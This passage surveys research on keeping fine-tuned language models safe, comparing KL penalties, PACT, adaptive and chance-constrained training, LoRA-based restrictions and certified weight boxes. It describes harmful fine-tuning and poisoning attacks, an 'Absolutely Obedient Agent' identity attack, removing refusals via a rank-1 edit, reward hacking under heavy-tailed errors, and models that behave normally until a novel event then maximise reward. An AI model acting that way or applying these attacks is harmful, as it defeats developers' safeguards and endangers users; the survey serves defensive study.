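The weight given to a penalty can decide whether it works. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained small models on 300 harmful examples, dividing a total weight of 1 between the task loss and the KL term. With 0.9 on the task loss and 0.1 on the KL term, the models complied with more than 89% of harmful requests. With the weights swapped, the rate was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. The heavy penalty had no downside in this test because the data contained nothing useful to learn.

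Supervised training programs usually feed the dataset's response to both models and compare their next-token probabilities at each position, because sampling responses from the model is slow. These comparisons sum to the divergence of the whole response only if the model in training wrote the text, so the penalty is a proxy for the quantity in the harm inequality, whichever direction of the divergence is used.

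Many programs also put the reference model first in the penalty. Goel and colleagues write their general loss with the derivative model first, but their formula for computing it puts the reference first. Putting the reference first makes the penalty rise steeply when the derivative model stops giving a token that the reference favours, such as the first word of a refusal. This is sensible for preserving refusals, but it gives a weaker bound on harm.

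The program also needs text on which to compare the models. The customer's own examples are already available. Separate safety prompts are closer to what the harm bound covers, but they require an extra dataset and extra computation.

Finally, the penalty can vary within a response. An earlier method, constrained supervised fine-tuning, restricts the first few tokens more than the rest, because a refusal usually begins there. When Goel and colleagues tested it on purely harmful data, it kept the harm rate between 4% and 14%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, got much worse results when they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a poison ratio of 10%. The model still complied with 80% of the harmful requests in the public benchmark HarmBench, and it solved 56% of the maths problems, compared with 82% after unconstrained training.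 The two teams used different data, judges and settings, so a penalty's success in one set-up is weak evidence that it will work in another.

### PACT: a penalty on the words of a refusal

A uniform KL penalty gives a change in the word "cannot" the same weight as a change in any other word. Wang and colleagues found that a weak uniform penalty failed to preserve refusals, while a strong one interfered with the task. Their method, PACT, applies the penalty only to a few tokens that matter for safety.

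To find these tokens, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had safety training, with the base model it came from. The instruct model wrote safe responses to harmful questions. At each position in these responses, they calculated how much more probable each token in the vocabulary was under the instruct model than under the base model. They then averaged the differences for each token across positions and kept the 50 tokens with the largest averages. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

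They then changed the probabilities of these 50 tokens directly while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful prompts. A large increase cut the harm rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probabilities of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The measured drop may overstate the benefit, because multiplying the odds of "I" and "cannot" by almost 150 at every step could produce nonsense, which a judge would count as harmless. Barring the model from using the 50 tokens raised the harm rate only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways of avoiding a harmful answer.

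During fine-tuning, PACT compares the reference model's and the derivative's probabilities for the 50 tokens at each position in the response. It multiplies the reference's probabilities by the differences found earlier, which gives the most distinctive tokens the most weight. It doesn't weight the derivative's probabilities in the same way, so the penalty isn't zero even for an unchanged model. The penalty pushes the derivative to give the distinctive tokens higher probabilities than the reference did, which may be why some models ended up safer than they started.

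The other part of PACT deals with a problem caused by harmful training data. When the reference model is given a harmful request followed by the beginning of a compliant answer, it also becomes less likely to refuse, so its probabilities are a poor standard. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time with the prompt hidden and mixes the two sets of results. The share given to the hidden-prompt run depends on how much less concentrated the derivative's probabilities are than those from that run. The formula keeps this share between 27% and 73% at the start of the response, and the share shrinks over later tokens.

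Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles, using 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a moderation model, as the judge. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 83.2% and the harm rate on HarmBench was 7%.

| Training method | Task accuracy | Harm rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
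| Penalty on the 50 safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Weights on the safety tokens added | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Hidden-prompt reference added | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Fading over later tokens added (full PACT) | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens, the idea in the paper's title, reduced the harm rate by only four points, while hiding the prompt from the reference model reduced it by 41 points. The comparison doesn't show how well a penalty over the whole vocabulary would have worked with the prompt hidden from the reference model or with a different weight.

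PACT did less well on the maths task, where the same model's harm rate was 29.5%, though its accuracy was within a percentage point of that from unconstrained training. On the same task, PACT kept the harm rate at 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 87% and 86% without a penalty.

PACT's results are weaker on harmless data. When Wang and colleagues removed the harmful examples from the news data, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harm rate of 8% and an accuracy of 90.9%, while PACT gave 6% and 88.6%. PACT also can't provide a harm bound, because a derivative can match the reference on 50 tokens and differ greatly on the rest of the vocabulary.

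### A penalty that follows the estimated risk

Goel and colleagues keep the KL penalty on the whole vocabulary and change its weight during training. A risk score $s$ between 0 and 1 sets this weight to $0.1 + 0.8s$, and the task loss gets the remainder. The penalty therefore holds the fine-tuned model closer to the reference model when training on risky examples than when training on safe ones.

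The score can come from a simple classifier that reads the reference model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. It can also come from a judge, the language model gpt-oss-20b, which grades the responses from 1 to 5. Both scores had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with human ratings of harmfulness. The classifier adds almost no training time, and the judge adds about 18%.

Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples from the HEx-PHI benchmark and tested them on the same benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harm rate to about 97%, while the adaptive penalty kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. However, every training example was harmful, so the penalty's weight should have stayed high throughout. The adaptive method's harm rates of 9.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B are nearly the same as the results with a fixed weight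 of 0.9. The protection came from the heavy penalty, and the test provides little evidence about whether varying it helps.

Mixed data, with poison ratios from 1% to 9%, is a better test. The adaptive method gave harm rates of 1% to 9%, compared with 3% to 12% for constrained fine-tuning and at least 62% for ordinary fine-tuning. But in 14 of 15 comparisons across three of the five models, the adaptive method's harm rate is exactly 4.00 percentage points below that of constrained fine-tuning. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so the adaptive method's advantage over constrained fine-tuning needs independent confirmation.

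The adaptive design protects least when the data looks harmless, as customers' data usually does. A low risk score sets the KL term's weight near 0.1, which was too low to stop the damage from harmful data. Before fine-tuning, the five models had an average harm rate of 3.9%. After training on ordinary GSM8K problems, it rose to 16.1% without a penalty and 9.5% with the adaptive one. Phi-3.5-mini went from 1.4% to 19% despite the penalty.

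The maths results also can't show how much the penalty harms task performance, because ordinary fine-tuning itself made most of the models worse at the task. Average accuracy fell from 78.5% before training to 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.2% with the adaptive penalty, which helped by keeping the models closer to where they began. On the Alpaca instructions mixed with harmful data, the adaptive penalty lowered the win rate against reference answers, as scored by a judge, by about two percentage points.

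An attack can also work without openly harmful examples. Goel and colleagues used 100 examples to train models to describe themselves as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to begin every answer by agreeing. The harm rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.4% to 22.8% with ordinary training and to 16% with the adaptive penalty. The penalty helped much less here than it did on harmful data.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

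Emergent misalignment poses a similar difficulty. A classifier that reads only the prompt would probably miss a dataset of bad medical advice, because only the answers are harmful.

An ordinary KL penalty can be used without identifying bad data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty as one of four defences that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. It reduced emergent misalignment, but it also hindered learning on some harmless tasks that required the model to behave very differently from the original.

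A penalty on the task's own prompts is hard to apply without interfering with the task. Training on insecure code and training on a customer's unusual but legitimate coding style both move the model's outputs away from the reference model's, so the penalty discourages both. A penalty on unrelated prompts would leave more freedom to learn the task, but the developer would have to choose prompts similar to those on which the misalignment would appear.

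### Limiting the share of safety prompts that get worse

The methods above all sum a penalty over many tokens and examples, so a large change on a few prompts can have little effect on the total. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) propose a chance constraint, which limits how many safety prompts may get worse by more than a set amount.

Their method needs a set of safety prompts $\tilde{x}_i$, each with a safe response $\tilde{y}_i$. The degradation on prompt $i$ is the fall in the log probability of that response:

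$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \ln \pi_0(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \ln \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i).$$

A degradation of 0.1 nats means the safe response has become about 10% less probable. If the safe responses had been sampled from the reference model, the average degradation would estimate the reversed KL divergence.

If a developer limits the average degradation to 0.05 nats, the safe response could still worsen by 0.12 nats on 40% of the prompts and stay the same on the rest, for an average of 0.048. Entesari and Fazlyab prove a general limit on the share of prompts that can worsen by more than a given amount, assuming degradations are never negative. In this example, fewer than half the prompts could worsen by more than 0.1 nats. Real degradations can be negative, so large improvements on a few prompts could offset a decline on nearly all the others.

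The chance constraint limits the share of prompts above a threshold $\tau$ to a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

Entesari and Fazlyab set $\tau$ to 0.1 nats and $\alpha$ to 5%, so the example above would fail by a wide margin. But a count is hard to use in training because each prompt adds either 0 or 1. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the program can't use it to determine which way to adjust them.

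They therefore replace the count with a function that has a slope and is never below it. If the replacement satisfies the limit, the count must too. One candidate is $e^{\beta(\Delta_i - \tau)}$, which grows very fast for the worst prompts. For the experiments they chose a ramp:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i(\theta) - \tau),\ 0\big) \le \alpha, \qquad \beta = 10.$$

With these settings the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$, so the constraint limits the average worsening to 0.005 nats, a tenth of the 0.05 in the example. Improvements count as zero, so they can't cancel declines. Every worsened prompt gets the same weight per nat, whereas the exponential would give the worst ones more. The experiments don't include an equally strict limit on the ordinary average, so they can't show how much the change in form contributed.

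### The corrected training step

Let $g(\theta)$ be the left side of the ramp constraint minus $\alpha$. It is negative while there is room to spare and positive after a violation. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L_{\text{task}}$. The new method permits that step if

$$-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}} \le -\kappa g,$$

where $\kappa$ controls how fast a step may use up the remaining room. If the step fails this test, the program makes the smallest correction that passes:

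$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \mu \nabla g, \qquad \mu = \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The correction makes the safe responses more likely again, and its size $\mu$ changes at every step, unlike a penalty weight chosen in advance. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, a step can then use all the room left before the constraint is violated but no more, and the step after a violation undoes it completely.

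The guarantee assumes exact values of $g$ and its slope, but the experiments estimated them from only ten safety examples per step. A single prompt above the threshold would be 10% of the batch, twice the tolerance. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to allow for this noise. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight, so the step taken can differ from the corrected one. The extra calculation doubles the time per step.

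Even a perfectly enforced constraint wouldn't bound harm. A particular 100-token response may have a probability of one in a billion or less, so the fine-tuned model can keep that probability unchanged while changing the probabilities of almost all its other responses to the same prompt, including how often it complies.

### How the chance constraint compared with other methods

Entesari and Fazlyab first gave three models further safety training on 5,000 safe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful, which is a severe test. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and used Beaver-dam-7B to judge the responses to 700 new harmful prompts.

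The comparison includes seven other defences. Vaccine and Booster change the initial safety training, while SaLoRA, SafeLoRA and AsFT restrict how the weights change. Lisa alternates between task data and safety data and pulls the weights back towards the starting model. SafeGrad is the closest to a KL penalty because it alters the task update wherever that update conflicts with one that would reduce the divergence from the reference model.

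GSM8K is the most informative task because the models had the most to learn from it. Each cell gives the harm rate, then the accuracy, both in percent.

| Method (GSM8K) | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 / 28.0 | 43.4 / 38.0 | 55.3 / 18.5 |
| After safety training | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Unconstrained fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
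| Vaccine | 69.7 / 37.8 | 68.7 / 22.7 | 84.3 / 14.0 |
| Booster | 71.5 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 59.7 | 90.8 / 34.2 |
| Lisa | 53.2 / 29.0 | 62.2 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 42.7 |
| SaLoRA | 65.6 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 25.8 | 89.5 / 33.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 / 54.2 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 82.4 / 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 / 13.8 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

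On Qwen-3.5-4B, the chance constraint and SafeLoRA both kept the harm rate within a point of the safety-trained model's, but the chance constraint reached twice SafeLoRA's accuracy. SafeGrad's accuracy was twice the chance constraint's, but its harm rate was 13.5 points higher. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that it is only fair to compare methods that keep the harm rate at its starting level. Among those methods, theirs reached the highest accuracy on all three models.

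The customer may see the result differently, because the original Qwen-3.5-4B solved 28% of the problems before any of this training, slightly more than the 26.7% it solved after safety training and constrained fine-tuning. Qwen-3.5-9B also ended below its original accuracy, and Llama was the only model to improve. The 4B model's result varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and in a separate comparison the method reached only 14%.

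The two classification tasks show less of a conflict, partly because the original models were already good at them.

| Method | SST-2, Qwen 4B | SST-2, Qwen 9B | SST-2, Llama 8B | AG News, Qwen 4B | AG News, Qwen 9B | AG News, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 / 91.5 | 43.4 / 99.5 | 55.3 / 99.5 | 43.0 / 100 | 43.4 / 98.0 | 55.3 / 98.5 |
| After safety training | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 98.0 | 78.6 / 83.0 | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.6 / 85.5 | 78.6 / 85.0 |
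| Unconstrained | 54.6 / 97.3 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 91.5 / 98.0 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 / 96.3 | 60.1 / 99.3 | 85.1 / 96.2 | 68.0 / 93.2 | 62.2 / 96.5 | 85.1 / 90.3 |
| Booster | 66.5 / 94.3 | 62.8 / 94.5 | 89.4 / 99.5 | 67.4 / 95.2 | 62.2 / 97.2 | 90.5 / 97.2 |
| Lisa | 48.9 / 96.8 | 61.2 / 96.3 | 88.7 / 99.8 | 51.0 / 90.0 | 61.0 / 90.5 | 89.9 / 92.5 |
| SaLoRA | 54.0 / 97.5 | 67.7 / 98.3 | 91.0 / 99.7 | 55.8 / 89.8 | 68.9 / 92.5 | 90.9 / 98.5 |
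| SafeLoRA | 36.3 / 95.2 | 53.1 / 96.7 | 79.4 / 87.8 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 50.9 / 88.5 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 / 96.7 | 60.4 / 98.3 | 83.1 / 100 | 45.0 / 88.8 | 61.2 / 90.7 | 85.0 / 97.3 |
| AsFT | 37.1 / 95.2 | 52.9 / 97.2 | 80.0 / 98.2 | 37.4 / 90.7 | 54.7 / 89.2 | 80.1 / 89.2 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0 / 95.7 | 53.9 / 95.7 | 77.6 / 98.5 | 34.0 / 92.7 | 53.6 / 90.2 | 78.5 / 92.8 |

Less restrictive methods compare better on the maths task when the poison ratio is lower. With 5% harmful data, SafeGrad gave Qwen-3.5-4B a harm rate of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% for the chance constraint. A developer who chose the chance constraint would lose about 23 points of accuracy to reduce the harm rate by about three points. Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test a poison ratio of zero, so their results don't cover customers with clean data.

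The high starting harm rate is a bigger problem for a harm bound. The safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B already had a harm rate of 35%, and preserving that rate is of little use to a developer who needs a bound below 1%. As in the *SafeGene* experiments, the rate partly reflects the judge, Beaver-dam-7B. But with the same judge used before and after, safety training raised the harm rate of Qwen-3.5-9B by 11 points and that of Llama by 23. The chance constraint then kept both models near these higher rates.

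In an additional experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab started from safer models prepared with Antibody, a defence that changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. They then applied the chance constraint during fine-tuning. The harm rate rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and task. On sentiment classification, Qwen-3.5-4B's harm rate rose from 20.4% to 37.8% with the chance constraint, whereas it reached 27.3% with Antibody's own fine-tuning method.

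Entesari and Fazlyab explain that the probability of the safe responses doesn't capture all the safety Antibody had added, and that the threshold may need to be tighter for such a model. They report harm scores for each method but not the share of safety prompts that regressed beyond 0.1 nats, so it isn't clear whether training violated the constraint or satisfied it while the models became more harmful. In a separate test, raising the tolerance from 1% to 20% left the harm rate between 30% and 32%, which also suggests the tolerance isn't a good guide to the harm rate. They propose applying the constraint to the model's own responses, scored by a reward model, which would be slower but closer to what a safety evaluation measures.

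### Unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning

A KL limit relies on the reference model being a good standard. Cohen and colleagues argue that it may be a poor one in unfamiliar situations, even if it learned only from people who always behave well. When a situation is missing from its training data, a careful predictor is uncertain what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them common.

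They prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that gives weight to every computer program that might explain its data, with more weight for shorter programs. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a longer program could make the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predict whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs, so the predictor has to give weight to both.

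Suppose the longer program needs 1,000 extra bits. A model that behaves normally until the event and then maximises reward diverges from the predictor by at most 1,000 bits (693 nats) in total, however long it runs afterwards. A limit of 0.02 nats per token, the low end of the range for ordinary fine-tuning, would allow that much divergence after about 35,000 tokens. More training data for the predictor helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

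The theorem proves only that such a model exists. The danger also depends on whether training can find that model and whether the reward is flawed enough that maximising it does harm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that current models are too weak to show the full failure. The trained model's silent teachers support part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained model was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the reference model.

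The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model that would consider several plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns. These probabilities would add up to less than 1, and the model would ask a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those it considers, any model within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the trusted people. But nobody knows how to build such a reference model efficiently, so it has not been tested experimentally. The model might also ask for help often, and staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

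A harm bound uses the evaluated model itself as the reference, so how well that model imitates people doesn't matter. But its harm rate in unfamiliar situations is unknown, and a KL limit can't be used to estimate it.

### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a different objection, which applies even in familiar situations. If the reward occasionally contains enormous errors, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the original model and becoming no more useful.

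Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Now let the derivative choose a response with a reward above one million in one case out of 1,000 and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average reward rises by about 2,000, but its divergence is at most

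$$0.001 \times \ln(10^{12}) \approx 0.028 \text{ nats}.$$

Choosing even rarer responses gives a higher reward with less divergence. If the extreme rewards are scoring errors, none of this increase reflects better answers.

The trick fails when extreme rewards are rare enough. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, each extra unit of average reward gained this way adds about one nat of KL divergence, so a tight KL limit allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have light tails like this and are independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty improves true quality. They also tested several reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though future sources of reward may differ. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the share of software tests passed, can't have a heavy tail.

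When rewards are heavy-tailed, a high reward combined with a small divergence is poor evidence that a model has improved, but the harm inequality still holds. With 0.028 nats of divergence per response, a harm rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 1.5%, however large the reward becomes. This limit doesn't cover how severe the harm is, because a harm rate counts a catastrophic response the same as a mildly harmful one.

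## Limiting which weights can change

A limit on the weights affects the response to every prompt, because the same weights produce them all, whereas a penalty on outputs applies only to the prompts on which the training program computes it. If a developer could show that every model within certain weight limits has a low harm rate, fine-tuning within those limits would keep the rate low whatever data the customer uploaded. The main difficulty is working out how a change in the weights changes the model's behaviour.

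### LoRA

The most common restriction on weights was meant to save memory, not to protect safety. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in 2021. It freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor chosen before training. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers, about 0.4% as many.

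Each row of $A$ measures how strongly one pattern is present in the layer's input, and the matching column of $B$ determines what the layer adds to its output in response. So a rank-8 adapter can respond to eight patterns. The formula doesn't limit how large those responses are or how much later layers amplify them.

### How a small adapter can have a large effect

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activations. Let $u$ be that direction, as a column of numbers with length 1. To stop a matrix $W$ from writing anything along $u$, it is enough to subtract the part of its output that lies along $u$:

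$$W' = W - u\,(u^\top W).$$

The subtracted term is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1. A rank-1 adapter, with 8,192 trainable numbers for a matrix of this size, could make exactly this change. Training on ordinary lesson material may never produce the change, but limiting the rank doesn't rule it out.

Turner and colleagues (2025) found that training even a single rank-1 adapter could produce emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that set-up and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, once with one rank-1 adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. During training they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned. Misalignment rose sharply in both cases. Scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful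 requests, did not change strongly, so a test of refusals could have missed the problem.

The rank-1 adapter had few trainable numbers, but its scaling factor of 256 meant that the formula multiplied $BA$ by 256. Entesari and Fazlyab used rank 32 and a scaling factor of 4 in their comparison of defences, which multiplies $BA$ by only one eighth. They attached adapters only to the query, key and value matrices, which control how a model relates words to one another. Every method they compared trained these same adapters, and the models trained with no defence still became much more harmful, so LoRA alone wasn't enough to keep them safe.

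Rao and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage by alternating between training on risky and safe advice. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment. Further risky training didn't bring it back, but only because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, risky training made the repaired model misaligned again.

The same experiment casts doubt on using the adapter's weights as a warning signal. The rank-1 adapter's path through weight space turned suddenly at around step 200 of the first risky phase, as the team expected from earlier work. The path did not turn this way in the later phases, so a developer who watched only for sudden turns could miss a change in behaviour.

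### Freezing the parts that matter for safety

LoRA freezes every original weight, but the adapters it trains still change what the layers do. A stricter approach allows no trainable additions in the parts of the model that matter most for safety, which requires finding those parts first.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues estimated how much removing each weight would harm a model's safe responses and how much it would harm its ordinary answers. The weights that were important for safety but not for ordinary answers made up about 3% of the model. Removing them badly damaged safety and had little effect on general ability. But when the team froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest, cheap fine-tuning attacks still worked. A frozen weight keeps its value, but earlier layers can change the input it receives and later layers can override its output.

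Li, Yao and colleagues froze whole layers instead, also in 2024. They compared a chat model's activations on harmless and harmful requests and found a band of consecutive layers that was crucial for telling the two apart. Freezing this band preserved refusals much better than training the whole model did. Freezing a complete band leaves fine-tuning less room to change the model than freezing scattered weights does, which may explain the better result. But fine-tuning can still change the later layers so that they stop using the band's signal, so the method doesn't bound the harm.

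### Restricting the direction of the update

SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT let training change every layer that has an adapter but restrict the direction of the change. SafeLoRA, from 2024, needs the weights of both the chat model and the base model it came from. For each layer, it computes the difference

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and treats $V$ as a record of what safety training did. When fine-tuning is finished, it compares the update $\Delta W$ with

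$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|}.$$

SafeLoRA replaces the update $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ if the two point in sufficiently different directions. The matrix $C$ gives the most weight to the directions in which $V$ is largest. An exact projection would leave every update unchanged, because $V$ is the difference between two fully trained matrices, which usually extends at least slightly in every direction.

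AsFT (2025) uses the same difference during training, penalizing the part of the update that lies outside the directions of $V$. The penalty is based on the paper's finding that moving a model's weights along $V$ left it safe, while moving them in perpendicular directions quickly made it harmful.

Both methods assume that $V$ represents safety, but $V$ also includes changes in how the chat model follows instructions and formats its answers. Both also handle the sign of the update poorly. Subtracting all of $V$ would turn the chat model back into the base model, yet this update lies entirely in the directions that SafeLoRA and AsFT favour.

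SaLoRA, also from 2025, removes a set of directions instead of favouring one. It runs harmful prompts through the model, records each layer's outputs and finds the main directions $U$ in which they lie. The update becomes

$$\Delta W = (I - UU^\top)\,BA,$$

so the adapter can't add anything along $U$. This protects the layer's safety-related output only if its input stays the same. When an adapter in an earlier layer changes that input, the frozen matrix $W$ itself produces a different output along $U$. SaLoRA also assumes that the harmful prompts used to find $U$ represent the ones the model will meet later.

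In Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, models fine-tuned with SafeLoRA and AsFT kept a harm rate near its starting level but learned little of the maths task, and SaLoRA gave almost no protection. None of the three methods provides an upper limit on how much the harm rate can rise when an update follows its rule.

### A region in which every model passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from the guarantee. They look for a region of weight space around the reference model in which every model meets a stated requirement. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ be the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. A connected region $T$ that contains the reference model is a locally invariant domain if

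$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T.$$

If $\phi$ were 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, $\delta$ would bound harm and $T$ would be a behavioural envelope expressed in weights. In the experiments, $\phi$ counts classification errors instead.

Once the developer has such a region, customers can use any training method and any data, including an attacker's, because the guarantee depends only on where the weights end up. After training produces new weights, the program moves them to the nearest point in $T$, a step called projection.

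The reference model alone is a valid region but leaves no room for fine-tuning, so the aim is to find a large one. Searching over all possible shapes is infeasible. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore mostly use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit:

$$\theta_i^L \le \theta_i \le \theta_i^U.$$

Projection into a box is simple, because any weight that exceeds a limit is set to that limit. Compliance is also easy to check. If a developer published the limits, a company that downloaded a stranger's derivative model could check the model's weights against them without needing the training recipe or any safety prompts.

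### Checking a whole box at once

A box contains infinitely many models, so no one can test them all. Interval bound propagation instead calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take for any weights in the box.

Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and the box lets each weight move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The weighted sum is −0.1 at the centre and can move by up to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.3$, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.2. A ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, then gives an output between 0 and 0.2. The calculation then combines this interval with the intervals of the next layer's weights, and so on through the network.

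A classifier outputs one score per class. The method takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each of the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, no model in the box can misclassify that example.

The calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network once. Its simplest form requires activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Many language models use functions that dip slightly before they rise, so these models would need a modified version.

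The search for a large box uses the same calculation. Let $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ be the worst-case error on one example according to the intervals. The program looks for a box that makes

$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T, x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

as large as possible, and raises the weight $\lambda$ whenever the average worst-case error exceeds $\delta$. Because accuracy has no usable slope, the program uses the probability of the correct class during the search and issues the final certificate for the actual accuracy.

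A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the most learning on the next task had appeared early. The search had kept widening the range allowed for weights that barely affect the output, while keeping the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search. When the next task arrives, they use the box closest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

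Knowing what the next task will be helps a great deal. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. Using a sample of the new task's data to find and freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for it, and giving the available room to the rest, raised accuracy to 73%. Without such a sample, freezing 5% of the weights gave about 39%. The results varied widely between runs. A developer who sees a customer's dataset before training could shape the box in this way without weakening the guarantee.

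If the old examples are still available, the developer can also compute a new box around the updated weights and continue training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that this greatly improved learning in the harder digit tests. Safety prompts suit this approach because the developer can keep them indefinitely.

### The certified models were very small

The only network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full has two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. They trained it on five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair at a time, and it kept its earlier skills about as well as networks trained with standard methods that offer no guarantee. Finding the box and staying inside it raised the training time for two tasks from 16 to 43 seconds. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used a ResNet18, a mid-sized image model, but certified and retrained only its final classifier.

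The tests described as foundation-model fine-tuning have the same restriction. Language models from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies converted each text into a fixed list of numbers. A single linear layer then classified each text as hate speech or not, and the team certified only that layer. They trained it on one dataset of online comments and updated it on five others, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new data. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the first dataset. A similar test moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. None of the experiments certified the behaviour of a model that writes text.

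The main obstacle is that the intervals become looser with depth. Interval bound propagation calculates each output's bounds separately, so it can use a neuron's highest value for one output and its lowest value for another, although no single model could produce both. These impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

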